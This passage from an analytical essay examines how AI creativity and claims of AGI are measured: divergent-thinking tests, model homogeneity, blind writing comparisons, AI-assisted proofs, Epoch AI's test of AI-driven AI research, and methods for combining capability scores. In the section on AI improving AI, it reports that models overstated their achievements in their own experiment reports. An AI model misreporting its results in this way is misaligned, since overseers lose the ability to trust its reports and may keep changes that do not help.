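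Some of the OECD's examples also seem to be ranked in the wrong order. Writing a funny, personal and fitting wedding speech is a level 4 task, while beating a video game with an unexpected strategy is level 3. A chatbot that knows a few stories about the couple can probably write a decent speech, but most people would struggle to find a strategy that surprises experts.

### Thinking of unrelated words

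Most comparisons between people and AI use tests of divergent thinking, or producing many different ideas. One of the simplest is the Divergent Association Task, in which the test-taker lists ten words that are as unrelated as possible. A computer represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on the contexts in which people use it. The standard scoring uses seven of the words, which form 21 pairs, and the score is

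D = 100 × average of (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)),

where cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) measures how similar the vectors of two words are. It is close to 1 for "cat" and "dog" and close to 0 for words that rarely occur in similar contexts.

Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several language models with 100,000 people on this task. The best models, including GPT-4, scored higher than the average person. However, the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any of the models, and the top tenth scored higher still. In short creative writing, the models came close to people but again fell short of the most creative people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so this gap may have closed since.

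The size of the human sample makes this a much better baseline than most, but it is less clear what the score means. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that, according to research on people, the task mainly measures novelty and not value, the other half of the definition. As a check, it includes a program that draws random words from a dictionary, which can produce unrelated words without having any ideas. The task may still be informative for people because they have to search their memories for the words, and those who search widely may also be more inventive elsewhere. That link might not exist in a language model.

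The scoring also treats every list separately, so it doesn't penalize repetition across lists. GPT-4 put "microscope" in about 70% of its lists. Each list could still score highly, but someone who read a hundred of them would not have been impressed by GPT-4's originality.

Other comparisons have had conflicting results. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people outperformed models and others in which models outperformed people, and attributes the conflict mainly to differences in method. Its own study separates more creative people from less creative ones, which matters because the same model can outperform one group and trail the other, as in the study of 100,000 people.

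### Do models all have the same ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into a vector and measured the similarity of each pair. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page about success.

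The main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed this evidence and found it weaker than it looked. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so their vectors will be similar even if the ideas differ. When the researchers compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format do not explain all of the similarity. "Time" was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

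Their own 15 models, all from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, were nevertheless very fond of rivers. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. Some answers offered a menu of several metaphors, so the researchers also looked at the 617 that settled on one. They measured variety by the effective number of metaphors,

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of answers that use metaphor i. If two metaphors were equally common and there were no others, N would be 2. Among the 617 answers it was 1.86.

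Neither study shows that people would do better, because neither collected answers from people. If hundreds of people had to write a metaphor about time, quite a few would probably also compare it to a river, or to money or a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that just changing the instructions made the models' answers more varied. The models can evidently produce less obvious ideas, so part of the problem may be their tendency to give the most likely answer rather than a lack of capability.

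In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which some people wrote very short stories unaided, while others could first get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and better written, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with, but those stories were also more like each other. This affects what "human-level" creativity means, because an AI might have ideas as good as a typical person's, yet many copies of it would produce less variety than the same number of people.

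### Blind comparisons of writing

Blind comparisons let readers judge the value of AI writing directly. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked three AI models and graduates of creative-writing courses to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages in pairs without knowing which came from AI. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while ordinary readers were divided. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages, by a wide margin for style and a smaller one for quality.

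Boden would classify this as exploring, because the task was to write in a style someone else had invented. The result is strong evidence that a model can write in an existing style as well as trained writers, at least for a page or so, but it doesn't show that a model can invent a style or keep a novel coherent.

In a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, readers with no special knowledge of poetry rated AI imitations of famous poets above the poets' own work. The researchers suggested that this was because the AI's poems were easier to understand. An AI can please most readers without satisfying experts, so a claim that it writes at a human level should specify who the judges were.

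### Were the proofs of 2026 creative?

The proofs are new, and mathematicians had wanted them for decades, so they clearly meet the usual definition of creativity. It is less obvious which of Boden's three kinds they belong to.

Some of AI's creative results are plainly combinations of existing ideas. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field.

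The Riemann proof also began by combining ideas, but Alpöge chose which ones. In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that he had set himself and Claude to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and had found where to apply them. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument is based on one by Sergei Stepanov for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts how many times a polynomial has the same root, which mathematicians can find by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated in the ordinary way, so the new proof uses a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which imitates one repetition of a root. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

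The Unique Games proof is more plausibly a transformation. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles such as colouring the regions of a map with k colours, where each rule links two regions so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. Khot conjectured that, for a large enough k, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from puzzles in which no colouring satisfies more than 1%. Nobody knows a fast method for solving NP-hard problems, and most researchers think none exists.

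Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a way of writing a message with enough redundancy that a checker can tell whether the whole message is valid by reading only a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. She told Aaronson, her husband, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She wrote that the code was "some alien craziness" rather than either of the two well-known ones.

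If the familiar codes defined the space researchers were working in, the AI changed the rules of that space. But human specialists were also inventing codes. Three weeks earlier, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had rushed out a proof of a weaker result, the 4-to-1 conjecture, because they had heard that OpenAI was about to publish. According to Huxiu, that proof also depends on a new code. On this view, the AI and the human specialists were both exploring a large space of possible codes, and the AI went further. Boden's distinction depends on which rules we take to define the space, and mathematicians could reasonably disagree about that. Moshkovitz's remarks were also a first reaction to a paper she found almost impossible to read without AI help.

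The faster method for multiplying matrices in the October release may be a stronger example. It needs about n^2.25 steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, compared with roughly n^2.37 before, and Aaronson writes that it is completely different from the earlier method. Another result, on building quantum operations, was the opposite of what most researchers expected, which satisfies Boden's condition of surprise.

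The OECD asks whether an AI's work advances human thought, which is a more demanding standard. In 2024 it judged that language models seemed unable to do this, because they learn from text that people have already written. The proofs make that explanation hard to defend, since people had not written these arguments. But an argument changes how people think only once they understand it, and Aaronson wrote the day after the October release that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to write a readable version of the Riemann proof and gave up on it as an "unreadable travesty of slop" after more than 250,000 pages. He expects other mathematicians to simplify it massively, perhaps very soon.

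In each of these cases, a person had also chosen the problem. Choosing worthwhile questions is part of creativity too, and an AI could be superb at proving conjectures but unable to propose interesting ones. However, it isn't reasonable to require AGI to propose such conjectures or transform a field, because very few people do either at this level. By the same standard, the proofs go far beyond ordinary human creativity in mathematics, even if all of them are combinations or explorations. They are weaker evidence about fiction or design, where an AI can't use a proof-checker to confirm that it has succeeded.

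### AI that improves AI

McKinsey's creativity entry was mostly about an AI improving its own code. This doesn't fit a language model very well, because its abilities depend mainly on billions of numbers that were set during training, not written by a programmer. To improve itself, an AI would usually have to find a better way of training and then train a new model.

AI has made small improvements of this kind. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the Gemini models to write and test programs, sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by about 1%. AI also now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but this doesn't show whether it can find the novel improvements that McKinsey had in mind, because a researcher may already have decided what the code should do.

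In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The results are the share of the human improvement that each model achieved,

(A − B) / (H − B),

where B is the score before any improvement, H the score with the human method and A the score with the AI's method. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, for example, a share of 15% would mean reaching 43. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence of invention.

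The models' reports also overstated their achievements. This matters for self-improvement because an AI that misjudges its own experiments may keep changes that don't help. A proof-checker protects against such mistakes in mathematics, but a training experiment can give a misleading result by chance.

The test sets a high bar because Epoch AI compared the models with a method that had worked, and most methods that researchers try fail. A fairer human baseline would come from giving a group of researchers the same starting point, budget and time. Many of them might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. The low scores show that these models couldn't match a successful human invention, but not that they were worse than a typical researcher, let alone a typical person.

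## Can results on separate capabilities be combined into a verdict on AGI?

Researchers can easily combine separate results into one score, but the score depends heavily on the method. GPT-5's results in ten domains give 57% with a plain average, 49% with a somewhat stricter rule and 0% with an even stricter one. A yes-or-no verdict also depends on which people the system is compared with, which tools it may use and what "AGI" means, and researchers disagree about all three.

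### How GPT-5 scored 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 58% in a first draft of their paper. These are the scores in the revised version, out of 10 points for each domain:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half the marks for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; all of adaptation, or working out a sorting rule from feedback |
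| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of sound, most of images, half of combining senses |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | A third of fluency; all of avoiding made-up facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Half of perception, a third of producing images, all of reasoning and scanning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and music; a third of voice |
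| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from images and sound, on which GPT-4 scored zero. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. The two models scored the same on both kinds of long-term memory and on speed.

Nobody appears to have published a score for a model later than GPT-5. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and Jolakoski and colleagues were still using the 2025 scores in November. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But a new score might rise less than people expect, because the total measures only how far a system falls short of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so the famous proofs of 2026 couldn't raise the total.

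### Other ways to combine the same results

A plain average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with a kind of amnesia, unable to store any new memories, could still score 90%. They provide the total score for convenience but warn that it could mislead, and they recommend reporting the separate scores too.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and replaces the plain average with the generalised mean:

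M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores in the n domains, each as a percentage of full marks. The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. If p is 1, the formula gives the plain average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. If p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

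GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. For p = 0.5, we take the square root of each score, average the roots to get about 7.0, and square that average to get 49%. The geometric mean is 0% whatever the other nine scores are, because the zero for storing memories makes the product zero.

Instead of choosing one exponent, Fourati averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1:

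C = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M_p dp

This "coherence" measure gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, using the first-draft scores. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny floor, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. The geometric mean depends heavily on the size of the floor. On the revised scores, a floor of one millionth of full marks gives 15% and a floor of one hundredth gives 39%. The coherence measure is less sensitive, but it still rises from about 22% with a true zero to 36% with a floor of one hundredth. No test of memory is precise enough to justify one of these floors over the other.

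Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a version of Chollet's puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. These scores are closer to the measure's 24% than to the plain average of 58%. But percentages on different tests aren't on a common scale, so an easier set of puzzles could have supported the plain average instead.

Strict rules are also very sensitive to how the domains are divided. GPT-5's zero for musical judgement barely lowers its overall score because music is a small part of hearing, but its zero for storing memories reduces the geometric mean to 0% because storage is a separate domain. In a table of CHC abilities that Jolakoski and colleagues cite, McGrew treats storage and retrieval as one ability. If we merge the two domains in the same way, GPT-5 scores 20% for long-term memory. Its plain average over nine domains rises to 61%, and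 its geometric mean rises to 54%.

The same table lists touch and the control of movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out. GPT-5 has no body, so it would score zero on both. Adding them as two more domains would lower its unweighted average to 47.5% (570/12).

None of these changes can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. The ranking of the two models is therefore much more reliable than any claim about how close GPT-5 was to AGI.

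### One score or a profile?

A single score is easy to follow, and it makes selective quoting harder if researchers fix the domains and weights in advance. With ten separate scores, developers and critics can each quote only the ones that support their case.

Some decisions also need a yes or no. Aguilera Briones describes how OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. OpenAI would declare that AGI had arrived, and an independent panel would verify the claim. A capability profile wouldn't be enough for such a contract unless the parties agreed on a pass mark. In April 2026 the two companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying payments to technological milestones.

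The statistical argument for a single score is that abilities tend to be correlated. In people, one underlying factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test results. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks. If all abilities were so closely related, a single score would lose little information.

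However, the pattern seems to have weakened. On four of the benchmarks, the share was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The 64% is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. The earlier figures may be too high, because newer models tended to be better than older ones at everything. The benchmarks covered only knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, so the results aren't evidence that a model good at algebra will be good at visual tasks such as following a line through a tangle.

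A profile is more useful to anyone who has to act on the results. An engineer can see that GPT-5 needs a better memory, and an employer can see that it shouldn't be given work that depends on memory. But a profile also consists of averages, and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows that these can hide changes in the scores on individual questions. Suppose researchers add irrelevant text to 100 questions, and a model's score rises by 0.2 on half of them and falls by 0.2 on the other half. Its average stays the same, although every individual score has changed. In a real dataset of this kind, the average typically changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven. Reynolds therefore wants developers to keep the result for each item so that auditors can check it.

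Reynolds also argues that sound conclusions from separate studies don't automatically support a broader one, since the studies may concern different systems or conditions. This is a serious problem for claims about AGI. Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers, GEN-1 folds boxes and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but no single system has done all three. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which only helped to formalise and verify the company's Navier–Stokes proof. A more capable internal model produced the proof.

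### DeepMind's alternative

For each of their ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would report only the percentage of adults in their representative sample that the system outperforms. They would not combine these percentages into a total.

They describe three possible results. A system below the median in one or more faculties would probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's best score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They wouldn't go straight to a verdict even from this result, since no practical sample covers everything people can do.

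This approach removes the need to weigh memory against mathematics, but evaluators must still weigh abilities within each faculty. Perception includes sight and hearing, so they have to decide whether excellent speech recognition makes up for poor depth perception. Burnell and colleagues suggest a statistical model that accounts for each task's difficulty. That would be better than averaging the task scores, but someone would still have to choose the tasks.

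Scoring a system by the percentage of people it outperforms also works badly for easy tasks. If 95% of people get full marks on a task, a system that also gets full marks outperforms only 5% of people. Many of the abilities machines lack are ones that nearly everyone has, so the method needs either a rule for ties or harder versions of the tasks.

### Which people should AI match?

Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. But people who are good at one tend to be good at others. If the scores followed a normal distribution and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in eleven. An AI that passed this test would therefore be a better all-rounder than a typical person.

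The result for a single ability can also depend on which people AI is compared with. The best language models beat the average person at listing unrelated words, but not the more creative half of the population. Brooks compared AI with children, while McKinsey's example of surgery implies comparison with a specialist. Children are a sensible standard for basic abilities such as recognising a chair, because an AI that fails at these lacks something fundamental. But matching an eight-year-old in everything wouldn't meet most definitions of AGI, since children can't do most adult work.

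Experts are a reasonable standard for a particular job but not for general intelligence. Nobody is an expert surgeon, programmer and novelist at once, so nobody would pass a list that required expert performance in every entry. An ordinary adult seems the best standard for a claim about human-level AI. Most adults would fail if they had to reach the median in every ability, so researchers could set each pass mark somewhat lower, as long as they do so in advance.

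### Do human tests measure the same ability in a machine?

In a common memory test, someone hears a list of numbers and repeats it backwards. A person has to hold the numbers in mind, but a language model can look back at them in its input while it writes each part of its answer, which is more like reading from a page. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for this kind of working memory with text, although GPT-5 got only a quarter of the marks for visual working memory.

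Aguilera Briones points out that a century of testing people shows how to give and score these tests consistently, but not that they measure the same property in a machine. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the related "ascription fallacy" of inferring from human-level results that a machine works as people do.

Their main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on over ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its makers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues tested other language models on a standard two-step decision task, giving them information about how the task worked but no special training on it. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Good predictions are therefore weak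 evidence that a model reaches decisions the way people do.

This matters less for AGI than for psychology, because most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do rather than how it works. But Brooks's objection to using human tests still applies. Someone who can repeat seven numbers backwards can probably also keep track of a short set of spoken directions, because both tasks use the same limited memory. We can't assume this of a model that rereads its input. To justify using a human test on machines, researchers would have to show that its scores predict how well AI systems do at other tasks that need the same ability.

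### Should AI be allowed to use tools?

A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover both the goal and how the environment works. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, and 99.9% with one from OpenAI. According to AGI Society, OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

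People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so 99.9% seems the better figure for comparing Astra with people. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because ARC Prize's harness doesn't favour any one developer. Constantin's title is an overstatement, since keeping a record of earlier reasoning helps only if the reasoning is good.

Burnell and colleagues would include a system's built-in tools in the test. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

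Hendrycks and colleagues object to such workarounds, arguing that letting a model search for facts hides that it can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting memory of its own experiences. They would prefer a memory that continually adjusts the model itself, perhaps through an added module. If GPT-5 received full marks for avoiding made-up facts by using search, and for storing memories by using saved notes, its total would rise from 57% to 71%. Publishing scores both with and without tools would let readers see how much of the result depends on them.

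### One claim, several verdicts

After OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

In June, Aguilera Briones had examined what happens to such claims under different definitions. The test case was the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones reached these verdicts:

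| What the definition measures | Example | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | "Better than people at many tasks" | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic value | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Breadth and depth of ability | Morris and colleagues' levels | No, the models were only at the "Emerging" level |
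| A full profile of human abilities | The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues | No, because of gaps such as memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | No, the best competition entry in 2025 scored 24% |

A sixth position rejects any single shared definition, so it gives no verdict. Aguilera Briones argues that the claim sounds stronger than it is because it mentions a well-educated adult but compares the AI with that adult only on selected tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they require the AI to match the whole range of that adult's abilities.

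This is a fair criticism of the claim, but the example makes disagreement almost inevitable. Aguilera Briones composed the claim from common arguments instead of quoting anyone, and the word "many" would allow a system to fail at half of what people can do. A claim that named the tasks would divide the definitions less. Aguilera Briones also chose, grouped and rated the definitions alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether others would agree. The rating of the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues looks generous. It got the top mark for having a test whose outcome competent people would agree on, although Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores.

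The verdict based on Chollet's puzzles is also out of date. The 24% was on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. That removes one reason to deny that AI learns new skills efficiently, but ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Such a test can provide strong evidence against a claim of AGI but only weak evidence for one.

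Aguilera Briones concludes that more evidence about what AI can do won't settle the dispute by itself. This is true of systems with uneven abilities, because the definitions emphasize different strengths and weaknesses. But a system that matched people in every domain, learned new skills as efficiently as they do and could do most jobs more cheaply would satisfy all five kinds of definition. The disagreement should therefore shrink if AI's weakest abilities catch up.

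Until then, a claim of AGI is much easier to check against a test fixed beforehand. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success in at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The threshold of eight is arbitrary, and a system that met it could still fail badly at the other two, but both sides would at least know in advance what counts as a pass.
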